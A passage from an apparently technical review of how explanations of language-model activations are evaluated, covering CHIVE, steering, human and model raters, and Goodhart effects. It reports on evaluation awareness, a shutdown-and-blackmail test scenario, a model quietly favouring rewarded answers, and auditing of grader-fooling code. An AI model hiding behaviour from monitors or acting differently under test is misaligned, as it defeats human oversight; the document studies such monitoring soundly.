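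*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) was an early automatic benchmark of this kind, with yes-or-no questions on 12 topics such as hiring decisions and power-seeking. It avoided questions with objectively correct answers, because an explanation that simply taught calculus, for example, would help to predict the answers of any model that was good at calculus. The predictor, GPT-4, was given ten similar questions, each with the model's answer and an explanation. It was given no explanation for the question it had to predict, since that might have revealed the answer.

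None of the four kinds of explanation tested on two small models reliably helped GPT-4 predict the models' answers. The four were contrasting examples, the model's own stated reasons, and two measures of which input words mattered most. Without explanations, the average error (the KL divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities of "yes") was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it was between 0.08 and 0.10. GPT-4 did predict better when it received explanations known to be correct, so it could use good ones.

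### Experiments on behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues applied the same idea to tools that read activations. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), searches ordinary conversations for odd behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. The range was wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, only 1 of 30 responses had the error.

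Further edits supported the idea that the names caused the error. With the names "upper" and "lower", Gemma made the error 57% of the time. It still made the error 73% of the time when a comment in the code explained what the parameters really did. Removing the rest of the script made little difference.

CHIVE first samples 30 responses from the target model to each prompt. Most of the prompts come from real user conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 then reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, such as whether a response misstates a range.

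In the third step, Opus runs about 10 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt and samples 30 new responses, and a second model answers the fixed question for each response. In the last step, a judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause, and the pipeline keeps only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

Each investigation yields up to two true and two false claims. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Leaving out the edits in between reduces the number of labels that depend on chance. For example, renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are plausible because Opus selected each of those edits as promising enough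 to test. The labels come from measured behaviour, so they hold even if Opus's explanation of the cause was wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues also removed claims with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once, or effects that didn't recur when they repeated the edit. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

### No uplift from three tools

The main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8. It read the transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also call one tool up to five times. With the activation oracle, it chose a passage and submitted a question about it. With the NLA, it chose up to 32 tokens per call and received an explanation of each. With the SAE, it received descriptions of the 15 most active features at each chosen token.

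The table gives the AUC for the claims about Gemma, including runs with two other predictors:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini clearly worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either.

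Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to overturn the result. They varied the number of tool calls and tokens, rewrote the predictor's instructions, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. For short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's explanation of every token. They also dropped the quality filters and tested a target model that writes out its reasoning. None of these changes produced any uplift. The result is more credible because Karvonen led the work on activation oracles and the other three authors had helped to develop NLAs.

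The predictor did take the tools into account. In the randomNum case, one NLA explanation described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the parameter names. But other explanations were misleading. When a user asked what goals Twitch streamers set, without naming a channel, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from a default value in the description of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would have no effect.

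More than four-fifths of the answers that changed with the NLA became "no effect". Accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%. The predictor seems to have treated a cause's absence from the explanations as evidence against that cause. This inference is poor because verbalizers leave out much of what an activation contains.

Every claim is about a link between a feature of the prompt and a behaviour. The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both, but a language-model judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Searching every token, instead of only those the predictor chose, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints of a link appeared for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUC by 0.001.

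This may be why the same kinds of tool do better in auditing games. A planted trait often appears in an explanation as a concept that isn't in the prompt, so just naming it is useful. In CHIVE, the causes are already in the prompt, so the predictor needs to know which of them mattered.

### How far the negative result reaches

Nobody knows the highest score that a predictor could achieve, because some edits may have effects that no one can foresee without running the model. Explanations may therefore be unable to raise an AUC of 0.81 by much, even though a perfect score is 1.

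The predictors also had read-only access. Editing the prompt would have given them the answer, and steering the model or swapping its activations would have nearly done so. The result therefore doesn't cover tools that intervene.

The task is also a proxy, because anyone who can sample from a model can check a prediction by running the edit, whereas auditors most need these tools when no such check exists. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues add that the behaviours in published audits, such as writing code to fool a grader, are often more sophisticated than a coding mistake, and that models may represent them more clearly. They still regard the result as a bad sign for the harder cases.

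Karvonen and colleagues also point out that many statements in audits are causal claims, even though they don't look like it. For example, saying that a model saw its permissions bypass as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have refrained if it had not seen it that way. They advise treating causal conclusions as suggestive when tool outputs are the only evidence for them. This seems right. Their experiment is much stronger evidence against using explanations to say why a model acted than against using them to find out what it represents.

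Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mainly recommend NLAs for generating hypotheses, while CHIVE tests whether a predictor can judge a hypothesis it already has. Karvonen and colleagues therefore examined four case studies from the NLA paper in which an NLA had suggested a cause. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five hypotheses, ten times per model. The last two columns show how often the NLA's hypothesis was among the first three:

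| Behaviour | Cause suggested by the NLA | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering an English prompt in Russian | Training data with translated prompts and untranslated answers | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| Reporting the correct sum when a rigged tool returned a wrong one | The model had worked out the sum itself and trusted its own result | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Completing a rhyming couplet | The model chose the rhyme before starting the second line | 8/10 | 10/10 |
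| Repeating a wrong answer that its own working contradicts | The model had memorised the problem with a wrong answer | 10/10 | 10/10 |

The test has weaknesses. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, and other researchers had published the rhyming result in 2025, so the models may have read about it. A list of guesses also doesn't show which guess is right. For the rigged tool, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed the NLA's account with a separate method that traces how features affect an answer. But these case studies no longer show that anyone needed an NLA to think of the causes. A better test would count how many wrong hypotheses an auditor has to investigate with and without the tool.

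### An influence without its effect

In a simpler experiment, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence…*, Sood asked a model each question twice, once plainly and once with some pressure, such as a user's stated preference or a survey in which most people had supposedly chosen option C. An answer counted as swayed if it changed to the suggested option.

Sood then trained a simple classifier on the words in the explanations from two released NLAs. When a preference was stated, the classifier predicted the model's answer almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.992) and the direction of the pressure fairly well (0.814). It predicted poorly whether the pressure had changed the answer (0.601), and the answer alone predicted this just as well (0.616).

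On the survey, the explanations scored 0.577 and a linear probe on the same activations scored 0.859, so the activations contained useful information that the explanations lacked. On stated preferences, the probe scored 0.683, and its lead over the explanations was much smaller. The explanations scored between 0.829 and 0.920 on another dataset, but that dataset had only 32 distinct claims, and Sood considers it an easier test.

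To test whether NLA training rewards this information, Sood added a sentence to each explanation saying whether the pressure had swayed the model. Reconstruction was no better with the true sentence than with the false one, and both harmed it more than an unrelated sentence did. A verbalizer would therefore have gained nothing by reporting the effect. This result applies to the reconstructors Sood tested, which may never have seen such sentences in training, and another reconstructor might learn to use them.

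Bazzani and Mossing have a similar test for Qwen3-8B. They give the model 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If Qwen gets the last question wrong, they remove the misleading square and check whether Qwen's answer changes. A judge then reads the NLA's explanation of the activation at the last square and decides whether the square caused the error. Unlike in the earlier black-square test, the correct judgement depends on what Qwen would have done without the square, which isn't in the text.

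Scores rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, then levelled off even with longer training. Giving activations from more layers and positions to the NLA didn't help either. Bazzani and Mossing cite CHIVE and suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

The probe results count against that as a general account. Sood's probe detected swayed answers, and Denamganaï's detected the influence of a hint, in activations whose explanations mentioned neither. But a probe could succeed indirectly, because a model is easier to sway when it is unsure about a question. A probe that had learned to detect uncertainty would therefore do fairly well without finding any record of the influence.

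### Steering with an edited explanation

Researchers can also change the activation and see whether the model behaves as the explanation implies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this by editing the explanation. The reconstructor turns both the original text and the edited text into activations, and the difference between them gives a direction:

Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

They add this direction to the model's real activation h at the same token, with a strength α:

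h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

In the rhyming example, Claude Opus 4.6 has to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's explanations already mention a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanations. With enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

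The steering succeeded about half the time, and some endings were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the steering may only have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in five explanations of the token at the end of the formula and averaged the resulting directions. Steering with this average made odd answers much more common than steering with a random direction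 did, and every answer was still a number.

This is better evidence, because the edit doesn't name the answer it produces. But the original behaviour is fragile. It depends on the size of the reward in the formula, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. A random direction is also a weak control. In Hu and Greenblatt's maths experiments, edits borrowed from other problems corrected almost as many answers as the intended edits did. A stricter control would change an equally prominent but irrelevant word in the same explanation.

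Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captures a "latent belief" about the reward. Šekrst and Geld object that what it captures need not be a belief, because a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a particular answer, would respond to the steering in the same way.

Steering can work even when the explanations are poor. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) used it to shorten the written reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B, which often stops to check its work. Vitenko took 35 points in one solution where the model was about to express doubt. The last paragraph of each NLA explanation predicted the text to come, and he or she replaced it with a prediction that the solution would continue. The average of the 35 differences gave one fixed direction.

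Adding this direction at paragraph breaks shortened the text generated on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by only 0.82 percentage points. Yet the NLA had an FVE of just 0.30 on reasoning text, and an explanation that Vitenko prints contains a quoted sentence that isn't in the solution. Vitenko didn't test whether generic handwritten text would give an equally good direction.

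Subtracting the direction made the model express doubt more often, but the opposite edit, writing doubt into the explanations, produced a direction that did not. Successful steering therefore shows that the reconstructor turned the changed words into a direction that affects the model, but not that the rest of the explanation was accurate or that the model had represented what the original words described.

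### Matching activations is not matching behaviour

Steering with an NLA relies on a reconstructor trained to match activations, but an October 2026 experiment suggests that this objective can miss what matters for behaviour. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave models accounts of moral conflicts and asked whether the author of each account was in the wrong. In one version of the prompt, the user said they thought the author was. The researchers then compared the model's next-token predictions under the two prompts at every position of the same response, so any difference must come from the user's remark.

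They trained a small network to edit the activations under one prompt so that the model would behave as it did under the other. One version learned to match the other prompt's activations, and another learned to match its predictions. Their measure is the share of the original difference in predictions that the edits remove:

recovery = 1 − (difference after editing) / (difference before editing)

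For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the network trained to match predictions recovered 47.8%, compared with 20.4% for the one trained to match activations. For Gemma-4-E4B, matching activations could leave the predictions further from the target than no editing. The networks trained to match activations rebuilt them more accurately, but their remaining errors evidently affected the output more. These networks are not NLAs, so the gap for an NLA could be larger or smaller. Still, a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a rebuilt activation will have the same effect as the original.

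The experiment also found that part of the influence passed through unexpected places, much of it through the wording of the question and filler such as line breaks, indentation and punctuation. Swapping the activations at these tokens between the two prompts recovered 16.2% of the difference for Gemma and 19.3% for the DeepSeek model, several times as much as swapping those at the same number of random tokens. An auditor who reads explanations only at meaningful words could miss these tokens.

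Im and colleagues present their method as a way to learn things from activations that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. This doesn't contradict CHIVE's negative result, because the method relies on interventions, which CHIVE's predictors could not make.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness means a model recognises that someone is testing it. It matters because a model might behave better during a test than in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, so it has the chance to blackmail the engineer. Claude Opus 4.6 declined and said nothing about a test, but an NLA explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

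No one can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the NLA's explanations changed in the expected direction when the researchers made the belief more or less likely. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, and a language model graded the NLA's explanation of each. A transcript counted as aware if at least one explanation mentioned an evaluation. The grader agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

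If a transcript counts as aware when just one of its 50 explanations mentions a test, the score can be high even when such mentions are rare. If each explanation had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test, about 39% of transcripts would count as aware (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and use the score only for comparisons.

They first compared 16 evaluations with real use. The model counted as aware of being tested in 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested in its output. With only 50 transcripts, a measured rate of 4% is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from real use.

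The blackmail test was the only one in which the model openly mentioned being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. In that test, the NLA explanations indicated awareness less often than the model expressed it. Randomly chosen tokens seldom fell near the sentences where the model mentioned being tested, but even the explanations of tokens right next to those sentences didn't mention a test. So when NLA explanations don't indicate awareness, that is weak evidence that the model is unaware.

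For the second manipulation, the researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and on a matched control, and steered the model with it. On all six evaluations, steering towards awareness of being tested raised the NLA's score and steering away lowered it. For the third, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a request from someone in a lab. The score fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

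These results show that the NLA's mentions of testing are related to the model's situation. They don't show how strongly the model believes it is being tested, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. They also don't show whether the belief affects what the model does.

They also don't fully separate the model's belief from the verbalizer's own inference. The first and third manipulations change the text, and a verbalizer that recovered a typical exam question could infer for itself that this was a test. Some explanations name the benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think such inference is less likely with an NLA than when someone asks the model afterwards, because the verbalizer gets one activation, not the whole conversation. Steering is the better test because it doesn't change the prompt. But it adds a direction for testing to the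 activations, so it mainly shows that the NLA can detect that direction.

A text-only control would help with the first and third manipulations. If a language model's judgements, based only on the transcripts, rose and fell in the same way as the NLA's score, those two comparisons would not show that the NLA had detected anything beyond what the text suggests.

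## Ratings by people and by language models

A researcher can also ask a person or a language model to rate how accurate, specific or clear an explanation is. This needs no reconstructor or planted secret, and it covers qualities that the other scores don't measure. Neither kind of rater can read the activation, so they compare the explanation with the source text, the studied model's output or their own guess about what that model was doing.

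### Blinding and the main protocols

Raters may favour a method they know is new or one they invented, so blind ratings hide which method wrote each explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fact-checking verdicts, participants compared three explanations with the neutral labels "Explanation A", "Explanation B" and "Explanation C". Each participant judged the explanations for ten claims and took two attention checks, which helped the researchers screen out careless responses.

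Neutral labels may not hide which method wrote an activation explanation. NLAs keep the short paragraphs and topic headings of the Claude analyses they were first trained on, so a rater who has seen a few NLA explanations could recognise the style.

Some tests also hide the source text from the rater. In the Joseon example, a rater who sees the sentence can mark the claim that it mentions King Jungjong as unsupported. A rater who doesn't see it will probably accept the claim, but their answers to questions about the passage, for example, can show what a reader learns from the explanation. Neither rater can tell whether the activation encodes Jungjong.

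The most common protocol is a rubric, which tells the rater what to look for and how many points to give. Another is to show the rater two explanations and ask which is better. Many people find this easier than using a scale, but one explanation can win even when both are false, and the order of the options can affect the choice. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a simple way to correct for order effects when questioning an activation oracle. The researchers asked the oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", asked again with the options reversed, and averaged the results. The same method works for a judge that compares explanations.

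In a matching test, the rater must pick the source of an explanation when it is mixed in with decoys. The result depends heavily on the decoys. "Korean dynastic history" would identify the Joseon sentence among recipes and football reports, but not among other passages about the same court. People can't read vectors, so they can only match an explanation to a text. A verbalizer that copies the input would therefore score very well.

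A neuron can have more than one correct description. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed paid crowd workers a description and 15 inputs and asked them to select every input that contained the described concept. The researchers compared these choices with the neuron's activations, so the workers did not have to say whether they liked the description. Even the best description methods reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Two recent methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focused on the strongest activations and produced descriptions that were too specific.

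### Blind human studies of features

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic extracted features from a small one-layer language model and tested whether they were easier to interpret than its neurons. One researcher rated a mixture of both without knowing which was which. To avoid judging only the strongest activations, the team divided each feature's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled passages across them. The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

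The rater formed an interpretation and scored it using the 14-point rubric, with up to 3 points for confidence in it, 5 for how well it fitted the active tokens, 3 for how well it fitted the words the feature made more likely, and 3 for how specific it was. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means the rater often couldn't form any hypothesis about a neuron. The interpretations fitted passages with stronger activations better than those with weaker ones.

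The only rater was one of the study's authors, and agreement can't be measured with a single rater. But a difference of 12 points out of 14 is too large for ordinary rater error to explain. Later studies compared one SAE design with another, where the differences are much smaller, so the number of ratings matters more.

Google DeepMind ran two such comparisons in 2024. The first, in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, tested an SAE design that computes whether a feature is active separately from how active it is. Five raters judged 150 features from one model and seven raters judged 192 from another, in random order. They answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each feature was interpretable, without knowing which SAE or layer it came from. However, because of a software problem, the raters judged one group of features separately and so knew which part of the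 model those features came from.

The researchers scored the answers as 2, 1 and 0, and compared each rater's answers for the two designs at the same layer and part of the model, so that a strict rater wouldn't distort the comparison. The gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 (p = 0.060). The researchers concluded that the gated features were at least comparable to the old ones, but couldn't say whether they were better.

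In the second comparison, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) tested three SAE designs. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, which gave 405 ratings, or 135 per design. This time the raters saw examples from the full range of activation. All three designs received similar ratings, but the study could not have detected a modest difference. If about half the ratings were "Yes", the 95% interval for the difference between two designs would be roughly ±12 percentage points.

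Other researchers have rated their own features less strictly. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors inspected 30 random features per SAE, using the 20 examples that activated each one most strongly. They expected to be overconfident about some features that respond to several things and to miss some abstract patterns. Looking only at the strongest examples makes overconfidence more likely, as the interpretability illusion in BERT showed.

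The studies are small because the work is slow. In a user study for *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants took 25 minutes on average to describe two neurons of an image model and predict their activations on ten pictures each. At that speed, 100 neurons would take one person about 21 hours.

No published study appears to have asked blind human raters to score the explanations that activation oracles or NLAs produce. People have graded some of these explanations, but mainly to check a language model that then graded the rest. The best evidence from human raters is therefore about whether features are interpretable, and much of it is two or more years old. It does little to show whether a person can tell a true explanation of a single activation from a false one.

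### Convincing text and vague text

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* compared how convincing GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations of their own answers seemed with how well those explanations predicted the models' behaviour. In one example, GPT-4 said that a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, might be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said that pork belly would not be hard to find.

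For each question, each of the two models generated one explanation before answering and one afterwards, for a total of four. People rated how plausible each explanation was. The researchers also measured its precision, the share of related questions on which the model answered as the explanation implied. The correlation between plausibility and precision across the four explanations averaged only 0.012 over all the questions. Two people's plausibility ratings of the same explanations had a correlation of 0.388.

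Disagreement between raters can't explain a correlation this close to zero, because with ratings of that reliability, a single person's rating could correlate at up to about 0.62 (the square root of 0.388) with a perfectly measured quantity. But precision is noisy too, because the researchers estimated it from at most ten related questions. The four explanations also came from fairly similar systems. When the researchers made a model defend an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, and raters might well have noticed explanations that bad. The result shows that plausibility is a poor guide for choosing between reasonable explanations, but it doesn't show whether plausibility can filter out the worst ones.

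Fluent explanations of activations can be just as misleading. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues queried an oracle about a response on bypassing electronic locks, its answer was that users choose "C4YOURSELF" because the name is memorable. This answer is specific and confidently worded, but it has nothing to do with why the assistant responded as it did. The researchers found such errors harder to spot than errors in an NLA's explanations.

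Vague text has an advantage with raters because it gives them little to object to. When Bauer and colleagues replaced their oracle's training questions, its answers became more specific, and the number of hallucinations they counted rose at first. They attribute the rise to specific claims being easier to recognise as false. A developer who looked only at the hallucination count would have rejected a useful change.

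The problem is worse if one error makes a whole explanation count as wrong. Denamganaï describes a study that counted an NLA explanation as hallucinated if a judge found at least one wrong claim in it. Suppose each claim has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An explanation with one claim would fail 20% of the time, and one with ten claims would fail 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), although it would contain eight true claims on average. Scoring each claim separately removes the penalty for length, but a verbalizer could still score well by making only safe claims. A rubric that gives points for specificity, like Anthropic's in 2023, partly corrects for this.

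### What agreement between raters means

Researchers often report how often two raters agree, but raters who approve nearly everything will agree often by chance. Suppose two raters each judge 100 explanations:

| | Second rater approves | Second rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First rater approves | 80 | 5 |
| First rater rejects | 5 | 10 |

Each rater approves 85 explanations, and they agree on 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

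κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each rater approved 85% of the explanations at random, both would approve 0.85² of them and both would reject 0.15², for a chance agreement of 0.745. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. The problem is easier to see in the rejections, since the second rater accepted a third of the 15 explanations that the first rejected.

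*C2R* (2026), a paper on training SAEs, reports a similar contrast. Three people described 30 features and predicted their activity, repeating a task done by a language model. GPT-5-mini matched the people on 97.3% of the predictions, but the scores calculated from its predictions had a correlation of only 0.74 with the human scores. The researchers take both figures as support for using the model as a judge, but the correlation is the relevant figure for ranking features.

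In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, annotators had to pass a test before they could judge what an explanation implied about a new question. Even so, their average kappa with each other was 0.504 on one dataset and 0.265 on the other. GPT-4's kappa with the annotators was 0.486 and 0.296, so it could stand in for a person about as well as another person could, though people agreed little with each other on the second dataset.

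Ratings can also be wrong when agreement is high. Two raters who haven't seen the Joseon sentence might both approve the claim about King Jungjong every time.

### Language models as judges

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a grader to detect evaluation awareness, and it agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. The grader had to separate explanations that mention a test from those that only describe the format of the work, which is harder than it may seem. "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as mentioning a test because it names a coding benchmark, while "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" did not.

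Whether 97% agreement is good depends on how many of the explanations mentioned a test. If the researchers and the grader each found a mention in half of them, kappa would be 0.94. If they each found one in only 5%, kappa would be 0.68, and a grader that always answered "no" would have agreed with the researchers 95% of the time.

The team's 50 transcripts from ordinary coding are more reassuring about false alarms. The grader read 2,500 explanations and flagged only two of the transcripts, so it must rarely report a mention of testing where there is none, at least in coding work. The result doesn't show how many real mentions it misses.

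Most judges of activation explanations have a less precise task. Bauer and colleagues warn that language-model judges are noisy when they rate an oracle's open-ended answers, and that several of their own measures change with the wording of the prompt. Their versions of the oracle ranked in the same order when they repeated the training, which suggests that averages over many answers are more dependable than a rating of a single answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the model that checked their NLA's claims is generally reliable but sometimes puts claims in the wrong category. Zhang and Turner's experiment with false summaries relied on a judge's ratings of plausibility, and Denamganaï points out that they did not address whether such ratings are valid.

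Before using a judge, Sood tested it on 40 pairs of NLA explanations. The judge had to pick the explanation in each pair that came from a run in which pressure had changed the model's answer. It did very well when Sood added a sentence naming the influence, but much worse on unaltered explanations. Sood then planted a distinctive word in every explanation from a swayed run and in none of the others. The judge chose correctly only 43.0% of the time for one NLA and 70.5% for the other, so Sood relied on the word-based classifier instead.

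The planted word is a harsh test because the judge saw two explanations at a time, and a strange word in one of them doesn't reveal which run was swayed unless the judge already knows what the word means. Sood accepts that the set-up may partly explain the judge's failure. The added sentence is a fairer test, and the judge passed it. The experiment still supports Sood's main point that a judge's failure to find something in an explanation is weak evidence that it isn't there.

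Judges can also have preferences unrelated to accuracy. Research on language models as judges has found that they often favour longer answers and text like their own. This is a particular risk for NLAs because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizers are Claude models that first learned to imitate analyses by Claude, and other Claude models then judged their explanations. A judge from another model family would be a more useful check than a second judge from the same family. In *C2R*, the scores from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had correlations above 0.81, but the two models may share the same preferences.

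*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) is a good example of how to check an automated judge, although it scored the outputs of steered models, not explanations. Two volunteers who had no part in the experiments scored 180 responses from 0 to 10 and noted the passage that supported each score. For the 17 responses on which they differed by three points or more, one of the researchers decided the final score without knowing which model had written the response, how strongly the model had been steered or what scores the automated judges had given. Scores from a panel of three language models matched the final scores almost as closely as the two volunteers' scores matched each other.

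Researchers can also hide the passage from the judge. A judge that has seen a passage about a purge in 1519 may read more into the explanation "Korean court politics" than the words convey. Lek and colleagues hide the passage from their utility judge, and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* hides it from its question-answering model.

A judge that can't see the source can still fill gaps in an explanation with its own knowledge, as a verbalizer can, and the explanation then gets credit for facts it doesn't contain. As with oracles, researchers can control for this by asking the judge the same question with no explanation, or with one from another passage. The judge also can't penalise false claims without seeing the source, so the test needs a second judge that can see it.

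### When verbalizers disagree

Explanations can also be checked against a second interpretability method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported their NLAs' explanations, but that this support is hard to measure precisely because the explanations often make more specific claims than the concepts the features represent. For example, a feature for Korean history would support an explanation that names Jungjong, even if the activation contains no information about him.

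In *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of describing a model's state in words: asking the model itself (self-report), an activation oracle and an NLA. They first used 200 prompts from each of three benchmarks to test whether each method would indicate that Qwen2.5-7B was being evaluated. Self-report did so most often, while the oracle and the NLA did so less than 5% of the time.

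These rates don't show which method was most accurate. Every prompt came from a benchmark, so a method that labeled every prompt an evaluation would have scored 100%. Self-report also involves asking the model directly about testing, which may itself create the suspicion. The order changed with other models. The oracle reported awareness more often than self-report did for Qwen3-8B, but less often for Gemma-2-9B.

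In one answer, the oracle gave a bad reason that looks convincing, writing that "the structured format and specific layer mention suggest a controlled environment". The format and layer number came from the oracle's own prompt, where the software inserts the activations. A rater who had never seen that prompt could easily have taken this for a remark about the benchmark and approved the answer. The released oracles, which had more varied training, did not make this mistake.

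In a second test, each method had to predict details of stories before the models wrote them, such as whether a lighthouse would be old. An oracle trained for the task did about as well as a model trained to predict its own story from the prompt, so the activations added little.

The NLA can't answer questions, so a language model collected the predictions in its explanations and dropped any that only repeated the prompt. Of the rest, 60.8% matched the story. The explanations addressed fewer than 5% of the questions that the other two methods had to answer. When Bai and colleagues turned the NLA's predictions into questions, trained self-report answered 47.7% of them correctly and the trained oracle 27.3%.

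The NLA's 60.8% is hard to judge without a baseline. A prediction that the sea will appear fits almost any story about a lighthouse keeper, and comparing the predictions with stories from other prompts would show how many are similarly easy to get right. The NLA also had an advantage over the other two methods because all three were tested on topics taken from its predictions.

Bai and colleagues suggest that the methods may read different parts of the same computation, pick up different mechanisms behind the same behaviour, or produce plausible text with little connection to either. Their experiments can't distinguish these possibilities. If the methods do read different parts of the computation, two of them could disagree and both be accurate, so disagreement alone doesn't show that an explanation is wrong. Nor does agreement prove an explanation right, because all three methods start from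 the same language model and may produce the same guess.

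## What happens when explainers are trained to raise their scores

Scoring explanations doesn't change them, but training an explainer on the score pushes it towards whatever scores higher. A score that tracked the truth before training may then stop doing so. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Suppose an explanation's score S is its truth T plus an error E, both normally distributed and independent of each other, with S and T measured from their averages. Among explanations with a score of s, the average truth is

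average T = s · var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

If the two variances are equal, explanations that score 2 points above average are 1 point truer on average, so picking high scorers helps. But the formula only applies to the kinds of explanation it was based on. A trained explainer can write new kinds, including some with large errors that were too rare to matter before. Training will favour the ones with large errors if they are easier to produce than true explanations.

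*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a case from chatbot training, where a reward model approximates human preferences. Gao and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, the reward kept rising while quality, judged by a separate standard, fell. The usual training curves looked normal throughout, and only a test outside the training loop showed the decline.

### Training on reconstruction

The FVE is the usual measure of an NLA and, in effect, its training target. In some early runs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did without the supervised start, the FVE kept rising even as the text became garbled. They expect that enough further training would produce unreadable codes even with the supervised start, although they haven't seen this happen.

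Small changes to the reward matter too. The team applied a logarithm to the reconstruction error to limit the effect of outliers. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm slowed training but gave much better writing at the same FVE.

They also took verbalizers from four points in NLA training and taught each to answer questions. Those with more reinforcement learning weren't reliably better at answering questions, and the one from before reinforcement learning sometimes beat the later ones.

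Changing the target model can also bring its activations closer to the reconstructions. Dingeto trained small target models to do this. At every strength tested, this training removed details that probes had been able to read, and newly trained probes couldn't recover them. The models still predicted text as well as before, so their ordinary loss didn't show that the details were gone.

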